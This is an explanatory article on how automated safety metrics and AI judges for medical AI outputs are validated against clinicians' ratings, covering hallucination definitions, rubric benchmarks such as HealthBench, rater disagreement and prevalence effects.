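# Validating automated safety metrics for AI systems against expert human judgement

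## What automated safety metrics are and what they stand in for

An automated safety metric is a score that a program computes for an AI system's outputs without a person reading each one. Examples include the share of a chatbot's answers that a program identifies as containing a false statement, and the mark out of five that one AI system gives to another's summary of a hospital stay. Developers use these scores to compare versions of a system, and hospitals may consult them when choosing one. Validating a metric means finding out how closely its scores follow the judgement of qualified people on the same outputs, and for which decisions that is close enough.

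People want such metrics because expert reading is slow and expensive. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes a project in which three clinicians checked 13,290 statements from hospital summaries in 1,618 hours, or about seven minutes of clinician time per statement. The review also covers a study of an AI judge, which is a language model instructed to score, compare or flag another system's outputs (the literature calls this practice "LLM-as-a-judge"). The judge needed 22 seconds for a summary that took a physician about ten minutes. The number of outputs to grade can also be large. *InclusionMed* (2026), which ranks medical AI models, uses 4,200 graded answers per model on one of its five tests, or 92,400 answers for 22 models.

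### How the metrics score one note

Take an invented case. A woman of 71 with a severe penicillin allergy goes into hospital with pneumonia. She takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. Her doctors give her levofloxacin, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect, and they write in her record that she needs a clotting test three days after she goes home. An AI system reads the record and drafts a discharge note:

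> Admitted with pneumonia, treated with levofloxacin and improved. Continue levofloxacin for five days and warfarin as before. She has no known allergy to penicillin.

The note reads well but contains two serious errors. The sentence about penicillin is a hallucination, which here means content that the source does not support. Some studies use the word for anything false, regardless of what the source says. The missing clotting test is an omission.

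**Word-overlap scores** such as ROUGE and BLEU count the words and short phrases that a text shares with a reference text written by a person. Suppose a doctor writes "She has a known allergy to penicillin" and an AI system writes "She has no known allergy to penicillin." Six of the doctor's seven words appear in the AI system's sentence, an overlap of 86%, but the two sentences contradict each other. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review of 134 studies by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), describes these scores as measures of wording, not medical correctness. Genovese and colleagues describe an experiment in which one system wrote whole clinical notes in one go and another wrote each section separately. Their ROUGE scores were nearly identical, but people who read 40 of the notes found many more contradictions about the patient's age, gender and body parts in the notes written section by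 section.

**Claim-by-claim checks** compare the note with its source. A program splits the note into single statements, retrieves the relevant passages of the record, and has a model label each statement as supported or not. VeriFact, the system behind those 1,618 hours of clinician checking, works this way. This kind of check should catch the false statement about the allergy, but it would miss the omitted clotting test because it checks only statements that appear in the note. It can also raise false alarms. VeriFact often labelled clinicians' own sentences "Not Supported" because the clinicians knew things that the record did not contain.

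**Trained classifiers** learn from examples that people have labelled. A classifier returns the probability that a new text belongs to a class such as "harmful", and flags the text if that probability exceeds a threshold. The problems it can detect depend on what the labels covered. A classifier trained to recognise abuse or encouragement of self-harm would not flag the discharge note.

Other classifiers learn to recognise whether a source supports a statement. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) ran one called HallOumi on Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, for about 3,500 health questions. HallOumi classified 47% of the statements it could check as supported by the cited pages, or an estimated 57% after correction for its errors. The researchers also had a model grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians,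 and these grades had almost no correlation with the support rate (0.01). Errors in both metrics would weaken any true correlation, but probably not eliminate it. The support rate alone therefore gave almost no information about medical accuracy.

**AI judges** follow written instructions instead of being trained for a fixed task. The judge receives the record, the note and a request such as "rate the accuracy from 1 to 5", and returns a number. It can in principle detect both errors, but it can also return a 4 because most of the note is right and all of it is fluent. Some evaluators combine several judges into an AI jury by averaging their scores or taking a vote.

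**Rubrics marked by a model** break the question up. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, and the judge decides one criterion at a time. For the discharge note a physician might write:

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| States the penicillin allergy | +8 | no |
| Says that a clotting test is due in three days | +7 | no |
| Names the antibiotic and how long to take it | +5 | yes |
| Denies the allergy | −9 | yes |

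The note earns 5 − 9 = −4 points out of a possible 20, a score of −0.2. Both errors now lower the score, but only because the physician thought of them beforehand, since an error that nobody listed has no effect on it.

A program can check some criteria without a judge. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026), which tests AI agents that search the medical literature, deducts six points when an agent cites a source it never retrieved, and a program checks this using the log of the agent's searches. Criteria that need a judge can produce unexpected results. When Gumus gave his judge empty answers, it marked the penalty for refusing to answer as met on 14 of 30 questions, and he had to reword the criterion.

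### Three formats of AI judging

AI judges work in three formats, and *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) describes how each can go wrong. In one of these, pointwise judging, the judge scores a single output on a scale. Scores that are too generous can lead a hospital to pick an unfit system.

In pairwise judging, the model sees two outputs and picks the better one. This suits a choice between two systems, but it doesn't measure how good either output is on its own. A second draft of the discharge note that also denied the allergy might win because its layout was tidier, even though it would be just as dangerous. The model may also favour whichever output comes first.

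In pass-or-fail judging, the judge decides whether an output contains a defined violation. Pakull and colleagues call it the format closest to a safety guardrail, a filter that stops bad outputs before anyone sees them. Errors either let harmful text through or give staff so many false warnings that they stop trusting the filter. Rubrics combine two of the formats, since each criterion is a pass-or-fail decision and the weighted total is a pointwise score.

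### From metric to judgement to harm

Whatever its format, a metric stands in for what an expert would have concluded about the output, and the expert's conclusion stands in for what would have happened to a person. A physician calls the allergy sentence dangerous because another doctor might rely on it and prescribe penicillin. The physician is estimating this risk without observing the outcome. Perhaps no doctor would rely on the sentence, or the patient would speak up in time.

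Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, recall that critics in the 1990s faulted clinical trials for relying on surrogate endpoints, such as the level of a substance in the blood, rather than outcomes patients cared about, such as death from heart disease. They think the field of medical AI repeats this mistake when it treats clinicians' opinions as the truth.

Part of their argument is a calculation from 5,105 cases in which OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 and two physicians each judged whether an answer was free of factual errors. The model agreed with the physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with each other. The same labels could arise if the physicians were right about 88% of the time and the model 66%, or if the model were always right and the physicians about 79% of the time. Both scenarios are contrived and unlikely, but they illustrate that agreement with experts shows that a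 metric reproduces their opinion, not whether that opinion is correct.

Nearly all the validation studies discussed below test the first link, between metrics and expert judgement. There is much less evidence on the second link, between expert judgement and real outcomes.

### Alarms, misses and prevalence

For a pass-or-fail metric, a small table describes the first link completely. Suppose that experts and a metric both go through 1,000 discharge notes, with these invented results:

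| | Experts call it harmful | Experts call it safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric flags it | 40 (true alarms) | 95 (false alarms) | 135 |
| Metric leaves it unflagged | 10 (misses) | 855 (correct passes) | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The experts' judgements determine which notes count as harmful and which as safe. Sensitivity is the share of harmful notes that the metric flags (40 of 50, or 80%). Specificity is the share of safe notes that it does not flag (855 of 950, or 90%). Prevalence is the share of all notes that are harmful (50 of 1,000, or 5%).

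The metric gives a harm rate of 13.5%, almost three times the true rate, and 95 of its 135 alarms are false. There are so many safe notes that even a 10% error rate among them produces more false alarms than true ones. On a system whose notes are harmful 30% of the time, the same metric would give a rate of 31%, which is almost exactly right. A raw flag rate therefore means little without estimates of the metric's sensitivity and specificity.

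### HealthBench and HealthBench Professional

Many recent studies build on two benchmarks (fixed sets of test cases with a scoring method) from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The first, HealthBench, appeared in 2025. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) explains that it contains 5,000 conversations between a model and either a lay person or a health professional, and that the system under test writes the next reply. Physicians wrote the scoring rubrics, which contain 48,562 criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points.

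*OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces rubric criteria for a question from a person whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. They include +9 points for direct instruction on relieving the strain and improving posture, and −5 for an answer that does not advise seeking help if headaches, tingling or weakness get worse. A rubric can therefore deduct points for an omission as well as withhold them.

*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) lists five headings for the criteria: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. The total therefore mixes quality with safety and should not be read as a harm rate. In the study by Agnoli and colleagues, Google's AI Overviews earned 38% of the available points. The team had to examine the penalties separately to find that, where physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially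 harmful claim to avoid, 22% of the overviews made one.

An answer's score is the sum of the points for all criteria it meets, including negative ones, divided by the sum of the positive points. It can fall below zero, as with the discharge note. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) follows the official procedure and clips only the overall average to the range from 0 to 1. Ravichandran and colleagues, and Gumus in his own benchmark, clip each answer's score. This matters for safety because raising negative scores to zero makes a dangerous answer count the same as a useless one. For example, two answers that score −0.2 and 0.6 average 0.2 under the official procedure, but 0.3 if each score is clipped first.

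A model decides whether each criterion is met. OpenAI used GPT-4.1 and compared its decisions with those of physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the comparison data as 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, usually two per case. Agnoli and colleagues found that, on a random sample of 3,000 of these examples, GPT-4.1 matched the physicians slightly better (macro-F1 of 0.707) than the physicians matched one another (0.681). Macro-F1 averages performance on "met" and "not met" labels and reaches 1 when every label matches.

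The comparison between the grader and physicians is better evidence than most metrics have, but it covers only 34 criteria that many conversations share. It doesn't show how well the grader agrees with physicians on criteria written for a single conversation, such as those about the sore neck. These criteria seem harder to meet. Among the accuracy and completeness criteria, the AI Overviews met 91% of the shared ones and 43% of those specific to a question.

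Later users of HealthBench have also changed the grader. For example, the *KMed-31B Technical Report* uses GPT-5-mini, and *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning* uses GPT-4. Two HealthBench scores may therefore come from different graders. For this reason, *MeditronFO* (2026) compares models only under a single grader and does not compare its results with published ones.

HealthBench Professional followed in 2026. Its 525 conversations come from physicians who were testing a chat assistant for clinicians, and about a third are red-teaming, or deliberate attempts to make the system fail. Kaul and Khurshid count 1,135 criteria, roughly two per conversation compared with almost ten in HealthBench, so one wrong decision by the grader can change an answer's score much more. The official score, from 0 to 100, includes an adjustment for length. Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion,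 and in the AI Overviews study they scored a little higher on the original HealthBench. *InclusionMed* kept HealthBench Professional for its ranking and dropped the older benchmark, which no longer separated current models well. The agreement figures for GPT-4.1 come from the older benchmark and cannot be assumed to hold for HealthBench Professional.

### The steps of a validation

OpenAI's comparison of its grader with physicians is one step of a validation. Before that step, evaluators define the harm the metric should detect and collect ratings from qualified people who apply that definition. They then measure how far the metric agrees with those people. They plant known errors in outputs to see whether the score moves, and they correct the reported rate for the metric's misses and false alarms. They repeat the comparison across languages and groups of patients, and they look for ways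 a system could raise its score without becoming safer. They can then use the results to decide whether the metric may rank systems, select outputs for an expert to read, or replace the expert for some defined task.

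## Defining the harm the metric is meant to detect

Before choosing a metric, evaluators need to write down the harm they want to detect, the unit they will count, the scale for grading severity, and the source of truth for checking each output. Without these, a "hallucination rate" has no fixed meaning.

Suppose a hospital tests a note-writing system on 100 discharge notes of 40 sentences each. Doctors compare every sentence with the patients' records and find 60 sentences that the records do not support. These sentences are spread over 30 notes, and in 5 notes an error could change the patient's care. The hospital could report any of three rates:

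| What the hospital counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported sentences | 60 of 4,000 sentences | 1.5% |
| Notes with at least one unsupported sentence | 30 of 100 notes | 30% |
| Notes with an error that could change care | 5 of 100 notes | 5% |

All three figures are correct. A doctor who has to check the notes before signing them needs to know that almost one in three contains something to fix. A safety committee would care most about the 5%. The 1.5% is the least useful to either, partly because it depends on the length of the notes, so a system could lower it by adding harmless sentences.

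### An advertised rate without a definition

In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023), a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff, announced that it had generated more than a million summaries. The announcement gave a hallucination rate of "<.001" in one place and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1% in another. The company guaranteed its low rate by contract.

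The two figures match if ".001" is a proportion. A reader who takes it for a percentage gets a rate 100 times lower, or one in 100,000. If the rate is per summary, a million summaries would contain 1,000 severe hallucinations on the first reading and 10 on the second. If it is per sentence and each summary has 20 sentences, a rate of 0.1% would allow 20,000. The announcement left unclear both the unit and what made a hallucination severe. It also compared the rate with studies in which up to 10% of patient records contained serious factual errors, although a record may be much longer than a summary.

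Texas later investigated the company's advertising. According to the Texas Attorney General's press release on the settlement (2024), Pieces had advertised a severe hallucination rate of less than one per 100,000, and at least four major Texas hospitals were supplying it with patient data. Investigators concluded that the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals.

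In the five-year settlement, Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy correctly and to make sure hospital staff understand how far to rely on them. State law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World, *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims*, 2024), but the settlement included no fine. Pieces denied wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that it had "accurately set forth its hallucination rate" and that the state's press release misrepresented the agreement.

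Outsiders cannot tell from these announcements who was right, because neither the company nor the Attorney General defined a severe hallucination or named the unit in them. The hospitals also could not check the guarantee they had bought, unless their contracts supplied the missing definitions.

### Two denominators in one study

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) defined the rates they reported in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. On CREOLA, a platform they built, 50 doctors checked 450 notes against transcripts of the consultations, most of them mock appointments in primary care. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The doctors labelled a sentence in the note a hallucination if the transcript gave no evidence for it, and a sentence in the transcript an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing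 from the note. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected, and otherwise minor.

The first four rows below come from the study, and the last two follow from them:

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with the error | 191 | 1,712 |
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
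| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Major errors as a share of sentences checked | 0.65% | 0.58% |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues concluded that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm, which is true of a single error, since 44% of hallucinations were major compared with 17% of omissions. But there were more than three major omissions for every major hallucination, so a patient's note was much more likely to have lost something important than to have gained something false. This difference is hard to see in the rates per sentence because omissions were divided by the number of sentences in the transcripts, which was almost four times the number in the notes. Many transcript sentences were presumably greetings and small talk that don't belong in a note, so the omission rate would be higher than 3.45% if only clinically relevant sentences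 were counted.

The 1.47% figure also doesn't show how many notes contained a hallucination. If each of the 191 sentences came from a different note, 42% of the notes contained one.

The 1.47% figure is an average over 18 experiments, most of which used OpenAI's GPT-4 with different instructions, so it doesn't describe any single system. One experiment, in which GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. One of the best versions produced 3 hallucinations and no major omissions in 25 notes. In another experiment, clinicians wrote the notes themselves, with slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4 but fewer omissions, so whether people or software did better depends on which error is counted. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, the company whose product they were improving.

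Other evaluators have applied CREOLA's categories to whole answers to questions. *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, a report by the MHRA, the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, describes a test of SmartGuideline, a tool that answers doctors' questions from official guidelines. None of its answers to 333 questions contained a major hallucination, while 6 of the 80 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o did (7.5%). However, SmartGuideline wrongly replied that it lacked the information to answer 35 questions (10.5%), which GPT-4o never did. A metric that counted only hallucinations would have missed these replies. The report classes them as omissions, but they have little in common with a missing sentence in a note, so the 10.5% and CREOLA's 3.45% are not comparable.

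### Grading severity

*Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025) gives a reason for grading errors by severity. A summary that falsely records that a patient was vomiting may lead to the wrong care, while one that falsely records that the patient's wife was vomiting will probably have no effect. A system that hallucinates more can therefore be safer if fewer of its hallucinations are dangerous.

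CREOLA's division of errors into major and minor is the simplest useful scale. Asgari and colleagues added a second step, adapted from safety assessments of medical devices. They placed errors on a grid by likelihood, from under 1% to over 90%, and consequence, from a minor upset for one patient to the deaths of several. Likelihood here means how often the error appeared in the notes, not the chance that a patient comes to harm, which also depends on whether someone notices the error in time.

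Bednarczyk and colleagues (2026) adapted an engineering method called failure mode, effects and criticality analysis to AI-written clinical summaries. The method rates each kind of failure by how often it occurs, how serious it is and how easily someone would detect it. A dose of 5,000 mg instead of 5 mg might kill a patient, but a pharmacist would probably question it. A dose of 10 mg instead of 5 mg looks normal and may reach the patient. Detectability is harder to rate than severity because it depends on who reads the summary and how much time they have.

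A severity scale also needs a rule for statements that are true but misleading. The invented discharge note in the previous section included the instruction to continue "warfarin as before". The record supports this, but a reader could conclude that the new antibiotic requires no extra clotting test. Reiter would call the statement a hallucination because it leads the reader to believe something false. Under CREOLA's rules, the statement is supported and the error is leaving out the test. Either rule works if all raters follow the same one, but an evaluator who reports only hallucinations would count this error under Reiter's rule and miss it under CREOLA's.

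An average error rate can obscure a higher rate in the part of a document where errors are most dangerous. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026), 31 clinicians each answered 33 questions about the content of 30 summaries. They reported a hallucination in 3.1% of all answers, but in 7.8% of those about medication.

### Deciding what counts as support

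Some of those medication errors were open to dispute. One patient's letter listed vitamin D on admission, but not among the drugs at discharge. GPT-4o labelled the vitamin "unchanged". Some clinicians called this a hallucination because the discharge list did not include it, while others did not. They disagreed about what the letter had to contain to support the label.

Shrisvastava, Vachhani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, measured how much the definition of a hallucination can change the reported rate. They generated notes from 100 transcripts of medical consultations and gave the same notes to two AI judges. One judge had to flag every claim that nobody had explicitly stated, and it produced a mean hallucination rate of 35.2%. The other, which had help from medical databases, also accepted paraphrases, alternative drug names and inferences that a trained clinician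 would draw. Its rate was 9.1%, compared with 10.4% from human annotators.

Many of the strict judge's alarms were clearly false. One patient said he took Zestril, and the judge flagged "lisinopril", which is the same drug. It also flagged "nausea without emesis" because nobody had used the medical word for vomiting.

Inferred diagnoses are harder to classify. The same patient had burning stomach pain and had taken ibuprofen daily for six months. His doctor stopped the ibuprofen, ordered tests and prescribed a drug to protect the stomach, but never named a disease. The AI system's note listed peptic ulcer disease. Shrisvastava and colleagues treat this as a valid inference, and they argue that penalising it would push developers towards notes that are faithful to the transcript but clinically incomplete. The objection is that a later reader would assume the doctor had made the diagnosis.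 CREOLA's rules are stricter and count a cause that the model inferred without explicit support as a hallucination. "Ulcer caused by ibuprofen" would therefore be an error under CREOLA's rules but good practice according to Shrisvastava and colleagues. Studies of legal AI use other definitions.

The closeness of 9.1% and 10.4% is also weaker evidence for the lenient judge than it seems, because a judge and a person can flag the same share of claims without flagging the same claims. The researchers say the lenient judge still catches real fabrications, and give as examples an invented family history of cancer and an invented allergy. Neither appears in the sample note they print, which has a subtler problem. The patient said he had smoked for about fifteen years, and the note records a "15 pack-year history", which means a pack a day for fifteen years. A lenient judge could accept the phrase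 as a translation into medical language, although nobody mentioned how much he smoked.

Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* avoids a single cut-off. Abridge, which sells note-writing software, rates support on five levels: direct support, reasonable inference, questionable inference, unmentioned and contradiction. It rates severity separately on three levels. If a conversation covers only metformin and a blood-sugar test, a note that mentions diabetes would be an inference, not a fabrication. An evaluator who keeps both ratings can calculate strict and lenient rates from the same data, and can count harmless contradictions separately from dangerous ones. The difficulty is then in separating reasonable from questionable inferences. Abridge defines that boundary by whether most clinicians would feel confident drawing the conclusion, which only clinicians' ratings can establish.

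### A definition for the discharge notes

For the invented hospital, a usable definition could be this short:

| Element | Definition |
|---|---|
| Harm | A patient receives the wrong treatment, or misses a necessary one, because someone relied on the note |
| Unit | One note, which counts as harmful if it contains at least one major error |
| Severity | Major: a hallucination or omission that could change diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrects it. Minor: any other error |
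| Source of truth | The hospital record at discharge. Another name for the same drug counts as support. A diagnosis that no doctor recorded does not |

The note that denied the penicillin allergy and left out the clotting test counts as one harmful note under this definition, even though it has two major errors. The definition also rules out a claim-by-claim check as the only metric, because such a check would never detect the missing test.

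### Checking that the score measures the harm

A clearly defined metric can still measure something other than the harm it is meant to detect. Construct validity is the extent to which a score reflects what it is supposed to measure. Evidence for it includes convergent validity, which means that the score rises and falls with other measures of the same thing, and discriminant validity, which means that it does not simply follow measures of something different. For example, a hallucination score should agree with an independent check for hallucinations and should not mainly reflect the length of the text.

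General capability is the main rival explanation for a good score on an AI safety test. If models score well only because they know more, scores will improve with each new generation even if the models' behaviour becomes no safer. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, audited four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. They ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and compared the safety scores with results on two tests of knowledge, MMLU and GPQA.

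In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks, a model reads 571 records of agents at work and judges whether each is unsafe. The main score is F1, which combines sensitivity, the share of unsafe records that are flagged, with precision, the share of flagged records that are unsafe. Across 20 models, the rank correlation between F1 and MMLU, a test of knowledge, was 0.76, where 1 would mean that both tests put the models in the same order. Specificity, the share of safe records judged safe, had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU when calculated from the same answers. The correlations differ because F1 depends on recognising danger and specificity does not. Recognising an unsafe action takes some understanding, so a correlation with knowledge isn't a flaw in itself, but it becomes a problem if a developer reads a high F1 as evidence that the model will act safely.

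F1 has another weakness. In R-Judge 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that answers "unsafe" every time has a sensitivity of 1 and a precision of 0.527. Its F1 is:

2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than this, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Specificity alone would be no better as a headline score, because a program that always outputs "safe" would score a perfect 1.

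AgentHarm, another of the four, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. The small model Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models (0.89) but the worst specificity on R-Judge (0.04), meaning it labelled nearly every safe record unsafe. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect an inability to complete the tasks.

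There is some evidence of convergent validity for AgentHarm. After adjustment for knowledge, its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with a separate test of whether models give harmful answers to prompts designed to get around their safeguards. The estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 19 models, with a plausible range of 0.17 to 0.97. The evidence on discriminant validity is weaker. Wang and colleagues found no clear link between the safety scores and success at ordinary tasks after the same adjustment, but their sample could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more.

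Small samples misled the researchers at an earlier stage too. With seven models, specificity on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm seemed to trade off, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of the random sets of seven they drew from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A hospital testing whether a metric ranks systems correctly would face the same risk if it compared only seven, however many notes its doctors read for each.

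## Collecting the expert ratings

Once the harm is defined, evaluators can collect ratings from qualified people. These ratings, called the expert reference, are the standard for judging the metric, so errors in them affect the validation. If the doctors overlook a dangerous sentence, a metric that flags it will appear to have raised a false alarm.

### Choosing the raters

The raters should be people who would recognise the harm if they came across it in their own work. For the invented hospital's discharge notes, that means doctors who write or rely on such notes, and perhaps a pharmacist for drug interactions. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, reviewed 71 studies in which people rated AI answers about health. In 51 of them, all the raters were clinicians from a single specialty, and 22 studies had only one or two raters. Some studies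 asked clinicians whether patients would understand an answer, when they should have asked patients. Only 12 studies asked about potential harm.

Lay raters cost less than experts, but they may prefer different answers. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose the better of two AI answers to 25 questions in their field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs. It agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time, with the psychologists 60% and with lay people 80%. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time, and the psychologists 72%.

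The experts rejected answers that gave misleading dietary advice or suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked these problems and favoured detailed answers. The model is now several generations old, and with 25 questions the gap between 64% and 80% is only four answers. The percentages therefore can't be applied to current judges, but they show how a judge could seem more accurate when compared with lay raters than with experts.

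Chen, Wen and Zulkernine (2025) later found the same pattern in *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text*. They had four medical experts and GPT-4 compare pairs of summaries. On the simpler texts, GPT-4 agreed with the experts' majority 51% of the time and with the joint decision of two people without medical training 64% of the time. The lay raters said they had difficulty spotting factual errors in the longer documents, so the researchers left those documents out of the comparison.

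Expert time is probably most valuable on questions about harm. In *LLMs as Medical Safety Judges* (Diekmann, Fensore and colleagues, 2025), AI judges rated scientific consensus and grammar well but struggled with the extent of harm.

### Using a tested rating form

Raters also need a form whose questions they all understand the same way. Most studies in the review by Yang and colleagues used general rating scales or criteria that the researchers had written themselves. Only two used a validated instrument on its own.

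PDSQI-9 is a validated form for rating AI-written summaries of patient records. In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) adapted it from an older form for clinicians' notes. Nine specialists, including physicians, software developers and data scientists, revised it over three rounds, adding questions about citations and stigmatising language. Three senior physicians tried out the drafts until they agreed on the wording. The final form covers whether a summary is accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, well synthesised, properly cited and free of stigmatising language.

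To get summaries of varying quality for testing the form, the team used real records from 200 patients and told some models to leave things out or make things up. They calculated beforehand that each of five raters needed to complete at least 84 ratings to measure agreement precisely enough. The raters attended a live training session based on three example cases, practised, and then rated three more cases on their own. The raters started the main work only after they reached agreement on these three cases.

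Seven physicians completed 779 ratings at about 11 minutes each, or roughly 140 hours of work. The form clearly separated the best summaries from the worst, but this was an easy test because the worst came from small models instructed to make mistakes. Junior and senior physicians gave similar scores on the 48 summaries used to compare the two groups.

The main reliability figure was 0.867, where 1 is perfect. It describes the average of five physicians' scores and ignores differences in strictness, such as one physician always giving a point less than the others. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between individual raters and corrects for chance, was 0.575 overall and 0.394 for accuracy, the question closest to hallucination.

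The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliability changes with the number of raters. Applied to the published five-rater figures, it gives these estimates:

| Physicians rating each summary | All questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 5 (published) | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

A hospital that uses PDSQI-9 with one doctor rating each summary should therefore expect a reliability of about 0.57, not 0.87. The figure may be lower, because raters agree more easily when a sample includes very bad summaries, as the study's sample did.

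### Keeping the ratings independent

Raters should not know which system wrote an output or how the metric or other raters scored it. Chen and colleagues hid the systems' names and showed the summaries in random order. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), a study of a game-based method for refining hypotheses, the human raters received the same instructions as the AI judge but saw neither its labels nor one another's.

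Blinding is harder when AI models do part of the experts' work. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a test of 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury after a scan. Three AI models answered each question, and the majority answer became the reference. Clinicians decided the 11 cases where all three models gave different answers.

Clinicians then checked a sample and agreed with the majority verdict in 64 of 70 cases. They read the three models' reports, with the models' names removed, rather than searching the records themselves. In all six disagreements, the clinician sided with the outvoted model. Perhaps at least one model was right in every case, or perhaps the clinicians rarely looked beyond the models' answers. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that the review was not independent, and they chose this design so that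 clinicians could concentrate on medical judgement.

Agreement among models does not rule out a shared mistake. When 14 models checked AI-generated labels in *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 26% of the invalid labels got past all of them. If evaluators use models to prepare the reference ratings, some experts should rate a random sample from the original records without seeing the models' output.

### How much physicians disagree

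Even independent experts with clear instructions disagree. The largest body of evidence is HealthBench's 60,896 physician judgements, which cover 29,511 cases, each consisting of one conversation, one answer and one criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of these cases.

The criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variation in the "met" and "not met" labels and the individual physician for 2.4%, which left 81.8% at the level of the case. Excluding unusually strict or lenient physicians would therefore do little to reduce disagreement. When the researchers removed the votes of seven outliers, the dispute rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

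The 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between answers that meet a criterion and answers that don't. The dispute rate implies that about 60% of the total variation comes from physicians labelling the same case differently, beyond what any general strictness or leniency would explain.

Missing information explains some of these disputes. In a separate exercise, physicians had classified the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

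| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians can agree that an answer handles an open medical question well, for instance by explaining that the evidence is mixed. But if a patient has left out something important, one physician may want the system to ask for it while another accepts a general answer. A rule for what the system should do when information is missing is a better remedy than adding the missing facts to test cases. Adding them might reduce disagreement, but real patients leave things out, so a test without such conversations would miss a common source of danger.

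These categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may be inconsistency within individual physicians, but no physician rated the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas point to a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with atypical cells agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Evaluators can measure this inconsistency with little extra work by having each rater repeat a few items some weeks later.

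Experts can disagree much more when the question is broad. In the study by Chen and colleagues, four experts chose the better of two summaries or called a tie. All four agreed on only 19.2% of pairs, and at least three agreed on 54%. These figures are not directly comparable with HealthBench's, because four people have more opportunities to disagree than two, but "better" also leaves more room for personal preference than a specific criterion does.

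The same study reported that GPT-4 matched at least one expert 83% of the time, but random guessing would have done so on roughly 60% to 76% of the pairs, given how often the experts agreed. Disagreement makes a match easier. If two experts choose one summary and two choose the other, a random guess among the three options has a two in three chance of matching at least one of them.

### The best agreement a metric can reach

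Disagreement between experts limits how well any metric can match them. Suppose two physicians rate each case, as they did in 94% of HealthBench cases. A metric can match both when they agree but only one when they split. With 22.5% of cases in dispute, its highest possible average agreement with an individual physician is:

77.5% + (22.5% ÷ 2) = 88.75%

A metric that reaches 89% on such data may therefore have made no avoidable errors, and a claim of 95% agreement with individual physicians would need explaining.

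Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that physician disagreement, more than any weakness of the model, explains why the HealthBench grader, GPT-4.1, scored only 0.709 on macro-F1. But by their own figures, a grader that matched the physicians in every undisputed case and answered "not met" in every disputed one would score about 0.86. Perhaps no real grader would score that high, but some of the gap could come from mistakes that disagreement does not explain.

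Agreement between human experts is a useful benchmark for a metric's agreement with them, but a metric can exceed it. Two physicians who each make occasional errors will agree less with each other than either would with a metric that made none. If evaluators average several ratings or resolve disagreements carefully, they remove some of these errors from the reference ratings and raise the highest score the metric can reach.

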